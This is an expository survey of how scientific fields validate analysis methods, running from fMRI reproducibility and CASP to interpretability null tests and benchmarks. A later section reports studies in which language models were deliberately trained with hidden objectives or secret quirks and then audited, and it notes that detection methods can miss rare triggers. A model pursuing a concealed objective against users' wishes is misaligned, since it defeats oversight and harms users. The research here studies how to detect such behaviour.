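Researchers had been less consistent in adopting a strict first threshold for cluster methods. Eklund and colleagues had found far fewer false positives with a threshold of 0.001 than with 0.01. In the 2017 papers, about 71% of studies that used the SPM package set the threshold at 0.001 or stricter, compared with 23% of those that used FSL. FSL's default had long been close to 0.01, so some researchers were probably just accepting the default. Changing a software default may sometimes get more researchers to adopt a standard than publishing advice does.

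### The same scans in 70 laboratories

Correcting for false positives does not ensure that competent researchers get the same result. For *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (2020), Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues sent 70 teams the same brain scans of 108 people deciding whether to accept gambles. The teams had up to 100 days to test nine hypotheses, each about activity in a named brain region. They were asked to work as they normally would and answer yes or no for each hypothesis, and no two teams used the same procedure.

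| Hypotheses | Teams answering yes |
|---|---|
| One | 84.3% |
| Five | 21.4% to 37.1% |
| Three | 5.7% each |

On average, 20% of teams disagreed with the majority. Complete agreement would give 0%, and an even split would give 50%.

Most teams had similar maps of the brain before they applied a threshold. Afterwards, the number of voxels they called active ranged from none to tens of thousands for every hypothesis. The disagreement was about as large when the organisers applied a single threshold and one definition of each region to all the maps, so standardising only the last step would have achieved little.

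Smoother maps were more likely to give a positive result, and the smoothness came partly from steps other than deliberate smoothing, such as how teams modelled head movement. Software choice also seemed to affect the results, though a second statistical check did not consistently confirm this. Some differences were errors. Seven teams produced maps for two hypotheses that showed the opposite pattern to the main group's, and four of those teams had failed to separate the response to possible gains from the response to the task as a whole.

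The organisers also ran prediction markets in which researchers bet on the share of teams that would report each effect. The average share was about 28%, but team members, who had analysed the data, predicted 60%, and outsiders predicted 69%. Team members still ranked the hypotheses in nearly the right order, so they knew which effects were relatively strong.

The correct answers were not known, so the study could not show which teams were right. A combined analysis of all the maps supported hypotheses 2, 4, 5 and 6, although most teams had answered no to three of these. Many teams may have had weak evidence in the same direction that fell short of their thresholds. The combined map could also be wrong, because all the teams analysed the same 108 people and chance patterns in those scans would affect every map. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse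 analyzes*, which develops methods for combining such results, assumes that every procedure is correct, which was not true for the four teams with the modelling error.

Agreement can also depend on what analysts expect. *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience* reports a similar exercise with a technique that uses light to measure blood oxygen. At least 80% of the 38 submissions reached the same conclusion on five of seven hypotheses about the group, and agreement was lower where previous research gave weak or inconsistent support. This may be entirely because strong effects are easier to detect, but analysts may also have stopped adjusting their procedures once they got the result they expected, as Einstein and de Haas did.

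Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues recommend running several procedures on the same data, sharing complete maps and testing procedures on simulated data with a known answer. Germani, Fromont and colleagues have since published *HCP Multi-Pipeline* (2025), which gives results from 24 procedures applied to data from 1,080 people. They still describe the root causes of the variation as an open question.

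### Predictions made before the answer is public

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Researchers have long tried to predict the shape from the sequence, and they can check their predictions against measurements from outside their own field. Laboratories measure the shape by methods such as X-ray crystallography, which may take months or years. Every two years since 1994, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) has tested prediction methods by collecting predictions during this wait and comparing them with the measured shapes.

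Laboratories that have recently measured a protein's structure, or expect to soon, give the organisers the protein's sequence but withhold the structure. The organisers release the sequence and set a deadline, usually about three days for automatic systems and three weeks for human teams. Independent assessors then compare the submitted models with the measured structure, without knowing which team produced which model.

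The best-known score places the predicted and measured structures on top of each other and counts how many amino acids are close to their measured positions:

GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

Here P₁ is the percentage within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre), P₂ the percentage within 2, and so on. A model with percentages of 40, 60, 80 and 96 scores 69. Averaging over four distances gives some credit for a roughly correct shape and more for a precise one.

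In 2018 AlphaFold, a system from the AI company DeepMind, came first in CASP's category for proteins with no known relatives to use as models. Its successor reached a median score of 92.4 across all targets in 2020. The organisers informally regarded a score of about 90 as comparable to a laboratory measurement. Scientists argued over whether this solved the protein-folding problem, since predicting the final shape does not explain how the chain reaches it. They had much less reason to argue about accuracy, because CASP's published scores from every earlier round made the improvement clear.

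Agreement is easier when the answer becomes known only after teams have submitted their predictions. Teams cannot adjust their methods to fit it, and organisers cannot choose a scoring rule after seeing whom it favours. Everyone who enters has agreed to be judged against the measured structure before knowing the result. Most importantly, crystallographers can measure a structure without relying on a prediction method being right. As with a planted case, observers get the same answer whatever they believed beforehand, but here the answer is about a protein that exists in nature and that biologists already wanted to understand.

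Laboratory measurements can still be wrong, or capture only one of several shapes that a protein takes. In the 2020 round, even the best prediction for one target was a poor match for the reference structure measured by nuclear magnetic resonance. Researchers then used AlphaFold's model to guide a new analysis of the laboratory data. Predictions had become accurate enough to help check the measurements used to score them.

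Blind testing let researchers recognise success quickly when it came, but it did not make the problem easy. CASP had run for 26 years by the time AlphaFold achieved its high scores.

### Where the right answer came from

| Comparison | Source of the right answer | What it could detect |
|---|---|---|
| The 18 microarray articles | None, only the published result | Analyses that others could not repeat |
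| MAQC | Known proportions of two mixed samples | Wrong relative amounts, and differences between laboratories |
| Salmon scan and resting scans | No effect to find | False positives |
| The 70-team study | None | Disagreement caused by the choice of analysis |
| CASP | A laboratory measurement released later | Inaccurate predictions |

Where researchers had no right answer to check against, they learned how much they disagreed, and sometimes why, but could not rank the methods by accuracy. In MAQC and the resting scans, the answer was known because of how the test was designed, and each test could expose only some kinds of error. Only CASP had an answer that was not created for the test. The fields also differed in funding, difficulty and commercial interest, so these cases cannot show how much a known answer speeds up agreement.

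### Designs that interpretability could copy

The 70-team study would be the easiest to copy. Organisers could publish one model's parameters and ask many laboratories the same questions, such as whether a given layer represents sentiment and whether the model uses that representation. The fixed parameters would replace the brain scans, with the advantage that teams could run new experiments as well as analyse existing recordings. The exercise would measure how much conclusions vary between competent groups, but it would not show which conclusions were right, because even a large majority might share a mistake.

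For false positives, a network with random parameters is the obvious counterpart of the dead salmon. A more demanding test could be modelled on the resting scans. Eklund and colleagues found the fault in cluster methods because real scans contain patterns of noise that the usual theory did not describe. An interpretability tester could likewise keep a trained language model and real film reviews but label each review by coin toss. If a method set to a 5% error rate finds a feature for the coin-toss label in 30% of trials, it is reporting the ordinary structure of activations as a concept. This test would not show whether a feature that tracks the real sentiment label represents sentiment or exclamation marks.

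MAQC's mixtures could be copied by planting a mechanism at several strengths. Suppose a tester adds a component to a trained model that contributes m to an activation h, and then publishes four versions with

h′ = h + αm, where α = 1, 0.75, 0.25 or 0

A method that claims to measure the component's contribution should put the four versions in the right order, even if nobody knows what the rest of the model does. These published versions would be the reference sample, and they would be closer to a commercial model than a small network compiled from a program would be, just as the RNA samples had the complexity of the real cells they came from. The tester would have to keep the other parameters fixed, because further training could let the rest of the model compensate. Later layers may also respond nonlinearly to the component, so the order would fairly test measurements of h′ but not necessarily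 measurements of effects on the final output.

CASP would be the hardest to copy, because no outside laboratory will measure a language model's mechanism. The results of interventions on the model could serve the purpose of the crystal structure. If the teams had the model and knew which interventions the organisers planned, they could run them and submit the results without explaining anything. Each team would therefore have to submit its explanation first, as a program that predicts what the model will do when someone changes its activations. After the deadline, the organisers would choose the interventions at random, run them and score the predictions. Two different explanations might still score equally well, but an explanation that merely sounded plausible would probably do badly.

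## Controlled tests of interpretability methods

Interpretability researchers already use some of these designs to test their own methods. They run a method where there is nothing to find, or they plant a mechanism and check whether the method finds it. Some studies have no known answer to check against and can only show that two accounts of the same network conflict.

### Saliency maps from random networks

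Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues ran the field's best-known null test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced the parameters of trained image classifiers with random numbers, one block of layers at a time, starting from the output, and redrew the saliency map after each step. A map that explains what a network has learned should change as the random numbers erase that learning.

The simplest maps, which show the plain gradient (the score's sensitivity to each pixel), differed between the trained and random networks. So did maps from GradCAM, a coarser method that uses a late layer. But guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it works backwards through the network, produced almost the same picture of a bird from both networks. Guided GradCAM, which combines guided backpropagation with GradCAM, failed in the same way.

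Adebayo and colleagues also shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks to memorise the wrong labels. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, although the network had learned no connection between digits and labels. An edge detector, which uses no network, produces similar maps. People had found the maps convincing partly because they outlined the object.

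For some methods, the result depended on how the maps were compared. Integrated gradients adds up the effects of gradually fading in the image. Its map still showed the bird's outline after several blocks were randomized, but the signs marking whether each pixel counted for or against the label stopped matching the original almost immediately.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome also depends on the images. If a picture contains only a bird, maps from very different networks may all highlight the bird because there is little else to highlight. The researchers made images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. A correct map should highlight whichever object determines the label. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both did this, and both gave visibly different maps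 for a random network. The 2018 test had shown that a map can look the same without any learning, but it could not show whether the method or the image was the cause.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Researchers often judge SAEs by an automated interpretability score. After a language model has described a dictionary item, it uses the description to predict which texts in a new set will activate the item. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives the version in SAEBench, a shared set of SAE tests, as

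score = correct predictions / all predictions

If half the texts activate the item, a useless description scores about 0.5.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, checked whether scores of this kind depend on the network having learned anything. They trained SAEs on the Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models whose parameters they had replaced with random numbers of the same average size and spread. As a control, they gave a trained model new random numbers each time it read a word, even a repeated one.

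In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The trained and random scores were further apart in smaller models, which fits a 2023 finding by Anthropic researchers that automated scores differed between trained and random single-layer networks.

A random network can score well because it transforms its input consistently. Every time the word "serendipitous" appears, the network starts from the same numbers and mixes them in the same way. An SAE can therefore learn a feature that activates on that word, and a language model can describe the feature correctly, but the description gives no information about the effects of training.

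Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens each item responded to. In trained networks, items in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. In random networks, most items still responded to only one or a few tokens. The SAEs had therefore found something in the trained networks that was missing from the random ones, but the usual score did not reflect it. Heap and colleagues state that they are not claiming SAEs learn nothing from training.

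Researchers still rely on the score. *Sparse Transformer* (October 2026) uses it to show that a language model with few active neurons is easier to interpret. The model's neurons score 0.866, compared with 0.605 for a conventional model that predicts text equally well and 0.667 for a conventional model of the same width. These comparisons show that width is not the cause, but they do not separate what the model learned from what a sparse design would produce with random parameters. That would require a null test like Heap's.

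### Autoencoders with random parts

Another null test keeps the trained network and randomises part of the SAE. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Google's Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3-8B. In some SAEs, they froze the dictionary directions at random values. In others, they froze the encoder, which decides when each dictionary item is active. In a milder version, the directions could move but had to stay near their random starting points.

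The summary figures look bad for SAEs because the random baselines scored about as well as fully trained SAEs: 0.87 versus 0.90 on automated interpretability, 0.69 versus 0.72 at detecting a concept from a few items, and 0.73 versus 0.72 at editing one fact without disturbing others.

The mild version is less random than it sounds, however. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. A direction d can satisfy this rule and still be

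d = 0.8 × (random start) + 0.6 × (learned direction)

which has a similarity of 0.6 with what it learned. Two unrelated directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The rule therefore leaves room for a lot of learning.

The strictly frozen versions are a better null test, and they did worse on most measures, so training clearly mattered for those measures. With frozen directions, an SAE explained 58% of the variance in the activations, compared with 85% after full training. Its editing score was 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74. With a random encoder, only about 30% of items had an interpretability score above 0.7.

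Detecting a concept from a single item was the exception. Frozen random directions scored 0.70, the same as a fully trained SAE. The dictionary had 73,728 items, so some were likely to line up with any given concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves.

### A significance test against random networks

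Maxime Méloux and colleagues want researchers to make such comparisons routine. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, named after the brain scan of a dead fish, they propose running a method on the trained network and on B random versions of it. If k of the random versions score at least as well as the trained one, then

p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

If seven of 100 random networks match the trained one, p is 8/101, or about 0.08. Twenty random networks are enough to get p below the usual threshold of 0.05 if none of them matches the trained network, because 1/21 is about 0.048.

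They tried the test on three kinds of probe. The first read sentiment from BERT's activations on 1,000 film reviews. It did much better than guessing at every layer, but not significantly better than probes on 100 random versions of BERT at any layer. A probe for parts of speech beat the random networks only in the middle layers. The other layers may still contain the information, since much of it is already in the numbers that represent each word and survives a pass through random layers. Comparing a probe with guessing therefore gives the network credit for information that was in the input.

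The third probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using a small Pythia model. The input numbers alone accounted for about 45% of the variance. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly. By the final layers, the difference between trained and random layers was far too large to be chance, so this probe did detect something the network had learned to represent.

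The choice of what to randomise determines what the test can rule out. Randomising every parameter shows whether training affected the method's output at all. Randomising one block shows whether that block affected it, and shuffling the labels shows whether the method would report any arbitrary concept. Several of these versions need little computing, and none requires retraining the network being explained. But Méloux and colleagues call the test a low bar. A method that passes has responded to something training produced, but may still explain it incorrectly.

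### Too little evidence, or several answers that pass

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that many failures arise because the evidence often fits more than one explanation. This can happen when the data are too thin to choose between explanations, which the paper calls underspecification and associates mainly with probes, feature attribution and SAEs. It can also happen when the network contains several mechanisms that are each enough to produce the behaviour. The paper calls this overdetermination, and it mainly affects patching and circuit analysis.

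A tiny network illustrates the second problem. It copies its input X (0 or 1) into components A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1. A researcher tests each possible circuit by switching off everything outside it.

| Test | Whole network | Only A | Only B | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 0, but A forced to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X = 0, but B forced to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

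All three circuits are perfectly faithful on ordinary inputs, so two laboratories could publish different circuits, each with a perfect score. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out the only complete one and gives no basis for choosing between the other two. Forcing one component at a time shows that those two are incomplete.

When the data are thin, researchers can restrict the kinds of explanation they will accept, for example by allowing only very simple probes. Redundant mechanisms in a network require more varied interventions instead. It is obvious which interventions to try in this example, but finding them in a large network, where a backup mechanism may operate only in some contexts, is an unsolved problem.

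Some researchers believe that a network carries out one true algorithm, and they may object to the idea that several explanations can be acceptable. Méloux and colleagues reply that these researchers have even more need for evidence that singles out one explanation.

### Two accounts of how a network combines permutations

Researchers have had this kind of dispute over small networks that learn group operations. In the main example, the network receives two rearrangements of five objects and must name the rearrangement that results from doing one after the other. There are 120 possible rearrangements.

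In 2023 Bilal Chughtai and colleagues concluded that such networks represent each rearrangement as a matrix and in effect multiply the matrices. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), by Dashiell Stander and colleagues, studied the same kind of network and found instead that neurons sort the rearrangements into cosets, which are blocks of equal size that don't overlap. The even and odd numbers, for example, are two cosets of the whole numbers. Each neuron can signal whether the answer lies in a particular block, and combining enough of these signals leaves only one possible answer. Similarly, 5 is the only whole number from 0 to 5 that is odd and leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3.

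Wilson Wu and colleagues tried to reconcile the accounts in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024). They noted that the coset pattern guarantees correct answers only under several further conditions, and that Stander's team had not investigated how far those conditions held. They also set a harder test, in which an explanation had to yield a proof that the network would reach a certain accuracy, and the proof had to take less computing to check than trying every input. Their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained on five objects. They could not get a useful guarantee from either earlier explanation alone.

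*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the third study showed both earlier accounts, which had passed peer review, to be partly right but hard to compare because their methods differed. More recently, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) used approximate cosets to describe networks that learn clock arithmetic. Researchers had first explained these networks with Fourier transforms.

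This case is encouraging because a stricter test led to progress where two plausible explanations had not. But the networks had only 14,400 possible inputs, so researchers could check any claim against all of them, which they cannot do with a language model. Even with this advantage, more than half the networks lacked a 95% guarantee.

### Dictionary items that depend on the dictionary's size

Different SAEs can also decompose the same model's activations in conflicting ways. Patrick Leask and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs of different sizes on the same activations and inserted items from a larger SAE's dictionary into a smaller one's. According to Zezheng Lin and Fengming Liu's *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, about a third of the larger dictionary's items were missing from the smaller one.

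A second finding raises a more serious objection than missing items, which a small dictionary may leave out simply because it is small. When Leask's team applied another SAE to the items of the larger dictionary, many split into combinations of more general items that resembled those in the smaller one. An item for Einstein, for instance, split into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". An item that looks basic at one dictionary size can therefore be a compound at another, and the method does not determine which size is right.

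The result matters more for claims about how the model computes than for building detectors. Someone who wants to detect mentions of Einstein can use the larger dictionary and test how well it works, but anyone who claims that the model itself computes with an Einstein unit needs a reason to prefer that dictionary.

### How a patching score depends on the experimenter's choices

Activation patching involves fewer hidden steps than SAE training, but its results also depend on choices. Suppose a model reads "the capital of France is", and the researcher scores it by the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Logits are the raw numbers that a model converts into probabilities. On this clean prompt the score is 3.0. On a corrupted prompt with "Italy" in place of "France", it is −1.0. The researcher runs the corrupted prompt again, restores the clean activation of component A, and gets 2.0.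 The share of the difference that A recovers is

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2.0 + 1.0) / (3.0 + 1.0) = 75%

Another component, B, brings the score to 2.5 and so recovers 88%. On this measure B matters more.

The researcher could instead have measured the probability of "Paris". A word's probability is proportional to e raised to the power of its logit. In the following invented example, all words other than "Paris" and "Rome" have a combined probability equal to that of one word with a logit of 4.

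| Run | Logit of Paris | Logit of Rome | Difference | Recovery | Probability of Paris | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 5 | 2 | 3.0 | – | 71% | – |
| Corrupted | 3 | 4 | −1.0 | – | 16% | – |
| A restored | 5 | 3 | 2.0 | 75% | 67% | 93% |
| B restored | 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 88% | 26% | 20% |

The ranking is now reversed. A makes "Paris" more likely, whereas B mostly makes "Rome" less likely, so other words can still compete with "Paris". Both measures are valid, but they measure different effects, and a paper that reports only one can give a misleading list of important components.

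A different corrupted prompt can change the ranking too. If "Italy" replaces "France", a component that carries the information that the question is about a capital recovers nothing, because both prompts ask about one. If the corrupted prompt is "the currency of France is", that component may recover most of the difference, while a component that carries the country recovers almost nothing. Lan and colleagues warn about the choice of both measure and corrupted prompt.

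Patching can even identify the wrong direction within a component. In a 2024 study that Lin and Liu describe, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues patched what seemed to be the right direction for a feature and got the expected change in behaviour. They got the same change by activating a direction at right angles to it. The change in behaviour therefore did not show that the model normally used the first direction.

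### Mechanisms that the testers built in

When a mechanism has been deliberately built into a system, researchers can use it to check which of several explanations is right. In a 2017 test outside machine learning, the neuroscientists Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard tools from their field to a simulation of a 1970s microprocessor whose design they already knew. The tools produced orderly results that did not reveal how the chip processed information.

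In 2024, Rohan Gupta and colleagues released InterpBench, a collection of small transformers trained to follow known programs. During training, they swapped activations between inputs and penalised the network if its output differed from what the program would produce after the same swap. They also penalised the network when components outside the planned circuit affected the output. Researchers can then score a circuit-finding method on each connection it correctly includes or leaves out.

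Korznikov and colleagues planted features more directly, by constructing artificial activations. They created 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and formed each activation by adding about 20 of them. Some directions occurred far more often than others, as concepts do in real text. Each of the four types of SAE they tested explained about 71% of the variance. The TopK type recovered 43% of the directions, while the other three recovered only 7 to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

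The test favored SAEs because the activations were sums of a few independent directions, as SAEs assume. The failure on rare directions matters for safety work because an auditor may be looking for a mechanism that is seldom active, such as a response to a secret trigger. The auditor could not tell from the reconstruction score that the SAE had missed it.

### Shared benchmarks and their winners

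Several groups published larger comparisons in 2025. Aaron Mueller and colleagues released the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which has two parts. One tests whether methods can find the circuit for a task, and the other tests whether they can locate a known intermediate quantity, such as the carried 1 in an addition. AxBench, by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, tests whether methods can detect a named concept in a text and whether they can steer a model to write about it.

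A Google DeepMind team led by Lewis Smith compared sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with linear probes for detecting harmful requests. A linear probe on the model's ordinary activations was nearly perfect, even on kinds of request absent from its training data. Probes limited to a few SAE features did worse on the new kinds. The team announced that it would give SAE research a lower priority.

| Test | What supplied the right answer | What did best | How SAEs did |
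|---|---|---|---|
| MIB, circuits | Mainly whether the circuit preserves the behaviour | Fast approximations to patching, and methods that learn which connections to keep | Not the main comparison |
| MIB, known quantities | The steps of the task | A supervised search for matching directions | No better than single neurons |
| AxBench, detection | Texts with known concepts | Simple supervised methods, such as the difference between average activations | Not competitive |
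| AxBench, steering | Ratings of the model's text | Prompting, followed by fine-tuning | Not competitive |
| DeepMind's comparison | Labelled requests | A linear probe | Worse on new kinds of request |

In these results, SAEs perform worse than simpler methods when the testers already know which concept they want. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) found much the same across more than a hundred labelled datasets, including ones with few examples or unreliable labels. However, the comparison favours supervised methods because they learn from examples of the concept. People mainly want SAEs for finding concepts that nobody thought to label, and most of these tests do not measure that. Steering is also a poor test of explanation, since prompting performed best without explaining anything about the network's internals.

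The benchmarks are less consistent about which SAEs are best. SAEBench, which Adam Karvonen and colleagues published in 2025, scores each SAE in eight ways. They found that better scores on the usual measures, such as reconstruction, did not reliably lead to better results on practical tasks. Korznikov and colleagues report that two types, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, do very well on SAEBench, but both were among those that recovered fewer than a tenth of the planted directions.

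*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* compares two rankings of 90 SAEs that the researchers trained, one by automated interpretability score and the other by how well the SAEs could steer a model. The rank correlation, Kendall's tau, was about 0.3. Ignoring ties, this means the more interpretable of two randomly chosen SAEs is also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if the rankings were unrelated. A laboratory that used one score to choose between SAEs would often pick the one that did worse on the other.

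### Audits of models with a trained-in flaw

In the tests closest to real use, people look for a flaw without knowing what it is. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective. It would do whatever it predicted would be rated highly by a reward model, the system that scores answers during training, including things users would not want. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing about the objective.

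"Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives" (2025) tested whether four teams could find an objective that had been deliberately trained into a language model. The three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not. Sparse autoencoders helped because investigators could see which features were active when the model behaved oddly. But the successful teams could also search the training data for clues, so the exercise does not show how much of their success came from interpretability.

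AuditBench, a successor from 2026, makes the comparison more systematic. Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour and gave an automated investigator different sets of tools. Interpretability tools helped in some cases, but the investigator did best with tools that generated varied prompts and examined the answers. Some tools that revealed useful evidence when tested alone did not help the investigator reach the right conclusion. Success also varied with how the researchers trained the hidden behaviour into the model.

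### Do planted flaws resemble real ones?

That last result points to a dilemma in building planted cases. Testers cannot be sure what mechanism a model learned through ordinary training, but if they force a mechanism into it, ordinary training may not produce anything similar.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, studied how much the training method matters. Researchers call models with deliberately trained flaws "model organisms", after the animals that biologists study as stand-ins. They usually make one by training a finished model further on a small set of examples of the flaw. Julian Minder and colleagues had earlier found that such narrow training leaves an obvious trace. The average difference between the activations of the altered and original models was often enough to reveal the flaw, but this method worked less well when the training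 examples included unrelated material.

The team gave small language models, with about a billion parameters each, one of three harmless quirks. Some models believed false facts about baking cakes, some preferred Italian food, and some brought up submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters. The team used seven training methods for each quirk. Six altered a finished model. The seventh changed some of the data in the stage of original training where the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, to imitate a quirk that arises because the ordinary training data happen to favour it.

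A model that shows its quirk more often may be easier to diagnose, regardless of how it was trained. The team therefore adjusted the training until models with the same quirk showed it at similar rates, in most cases within six percentage points of the model whose quirk came from the altered original training data. They also checked that the quirks rarely appeared in unrelated conversations, and excluded a group of models whose quirk an investigator could guess from their ordinary answers. They examined the remaining 61 models with four methods. One of these, the activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

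How easily the methods found a quirk still varied greatly. The more realistic training often made quirks harder to find. Quirks were generally much harder to find in another 96 models, which were trained to imitate the answers of a model that either had the quirk or was instructed to act it out. No other training method consistently made detection easy or hard across quirks, models and interpretability methods. SAEs gave so little usable signal that the team left them out of the main results.

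These findings suggest that earlier tests overstated how well interpretability methods would work on flaws from ordinary training, but they do not show by how much. The models were small, the quirks were harmless, and even the realistic version was planted at one stage of training. Flaws that emerge gradually over a whole training run might be harder to find, or easier because they affect more of the model's behaviour.

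The main tests also gave the methods an advantage by comparing each quirky model with the version it came from. An auditor may not be able to do this, because if a flaw arose during ordinary training, every earlier version capable enough to compare may already have it.

This experiment addresses the earlier doubt that a method might pass any number of planted tests and still fail on real models. If a method found the same quirk under all seven kinds of training, and in the models that learned it by imitation, it would be less likely that the method had only detected how the testers planted the quirk.

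## What papers, audits and surveys show about agreement among interpretability researchers

Tests on random networks and planted mechanisms can show that a method fails. Researchers in a field agree about the method only if they hear of such results and change what they rely on. Nobody can observe this directly, so outsiders have to infer it from what researchers cite, what they claim in papers, and what they say when asked.

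### Citations as a sign of agreement

*The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation* (Shwed and Bearman, 2010) measures agreement using the idea that researchers who disagree may mostly cite their own side. The two sociologists wanted a procedure that needed no expert judgment. Their project summary on Grantome describes such a procedure as unbiased, and as democratic because it lets the public estimate the state of a science independently.

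The measure depends on how far a network of papers divides into separate groups, which network researchers call its modularity. *The independence paradox in scientific careers* (2024) gives the standard formula as

Q = (1/2m) Σ [A_ij − k_i k_j / 2m] δ(c_i, c_j)

The sum runs over all pairs of papers i and j. A_ij is 1 if a link joins the two papers and 0 otherwise, k is the number of links a paper has, and m is the number of links in the network. The subtracted fraction is roughly the number of links expected by chance between the two papers, given how many links each has. The last term, δ, is 1 if both papers are in the same group and 0 otherwise.

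Suppose six papers form two groups of three. Each paper is linked to the other two in its group, and a single link joins the groups. Six of the seven links, or 86%, lie inside a group, compared with 50% expected by chance. Q is the difference, 0.36. If four more links join the groups, only 6 of 11 links, or 55%, lie inside a group. The chance figure is still 50%, so Q for the same division falls to about 0.05. In a real network, nobody knows the groups beforehand, so a program searches for the division that gives the highest Q.

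Shwed and Bearman found that as a consensus forms, divisions of this kind matter less to the network as a whole. Their settled cases included that smoking causes cancer and that coffee does not, so the measure can detect agreement that an effect is absent. They also applied it to two questions they regarded as still contested: whether mobile phones cause cancer and whether vaccines are linked to autism.

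*Symmetry Is Beautiful* (Shwed and Bearman, 2012) describes three paths a research literature can take. Climate research follows a spiral, in which recent answers quickly raise new questions in new areas. Smoking research in the 1950s was cyclical and stagnated on old questions. Research on vaccines and autism stayed flat because scientists kept responding to irrelevant outside criticism.

Other sociologists have used the method where agreement had legal consequences. While the US Supreme Court was considering same-sex marriage, a justice said that sociologists disagreed considerably about how children of same-sex couples fare. In *Scientific consensus, the law, and same sex parenting outcomes*, adams and Light (2015) looked for when modularity became low and stayed low. They concluded that researchers had reached a consensus early in the twenty-first century that these children fare no differently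 from others. They warned that a consensus can change.

The main audits and surveys of interpretability research count what papers contain and do not use this measure. Smoking researchers were arguing about one proposition, while interpretability papers make many claims about many methods. To apply the measure, someone would first have to choose a narrow claim, for example that sparse autoencoder features are units the model computes with, and then collect the relevant papers.

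### When a citation is a criticism

Bruggeman, Traag and Uitermark (2012), in *Detecting communities through network data*, object that scientists also cite work to reject it. They extended the modularity method to include hostile citations and found that even a small proportion of these significantly changed the groups it detects. Unless hostile citations are separated out, they argue, the groups are specialised subfields rather than opposing camps. They also doubt that researchers who don't cite each other necessarily disagree.

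Shwed and Bearman reply that their critics misunderstand what the groups do in the procedure. Identifying hostile citations would take expert judgment, which would bring back the bias they had set out to avoid.

They are right about the cost, but the ambiguity remains. In the example with six papers, the four new links that reduced Q could all be citations made to dispute the other group's results. Interpretability has many such citations. Lin and Liu, for instance, cite well-known papers on circuits and SAEs to argue that those papers' causal claims lack support.

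Modularity can also change, or appear, for reasons unrelated to belief. *Mapping Interdisciplinary Fields* reports that modularity in two HIV/AIDS journals rose over two decades, except for a sharp drop in the late 1990s after the journals decided to label articles by discipline. The labels are very unlikely to have changed what researchers thought about the virus. *Modularity maximization considered harmful* explains that a program that searches for the highest modularity will find groups even in networks with random links, because it chooses the division after seeing the links. Anyone who uses the measure therefore needs a null test, as does anyone who trains an SAE.

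Even when citations show that people accept a claim, they may have accepted it on poor grounds. Greenberg (2009) mapped the citations behind a single claim and found that selective and distorted citing had given it authority the evidence did not support. The same distortions appeared in funded grant proposals.

McFarland and co-authors instead measure consensus from the wording of articles, and find consistent differences between the natural and the social sciences. This method avoids having to decide what each citation means, but people can use the same term to mean different things, as interpretability researchers do with "mechanistic".

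### Two communities and the same debates

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes four uses of the term "mechanistic interpretability". In the strictest sense, it means explaining a model by the causal steps inside it. Many people use it for any study of a model's internals. It can also mean work by a particular community, whatever the method, or all research on AI interpretability.

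They trace the confusion to two groups that developed separately. Researchers in natural language processing were looking for linguistic structure inside neural networks by 2016. They had their own workshop, BlackboxNLP, from 2018, and a track at their field's main conference from 2020. Also in 2020, Chris Olah introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in a series of posts by OpenAI researchers on image models, to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which many researchers had begun to doubt. This approach was new in image research, but when Olah and others turned to language models in 2021, their goals and methods continued what language researchers were already doing.

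The newcomers often came from outside language research, or outside machine learning altogether, and many worried that AI might threaten human survival. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their findings on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed publication because they thought it would speed up the development of dangerous AI capabilities. Many language researchers did not know this community existed. Once members began publishing at conferences, language researchers complained on social media that the newcomers were reinventing old tools and ignoring about five years of earlier work.

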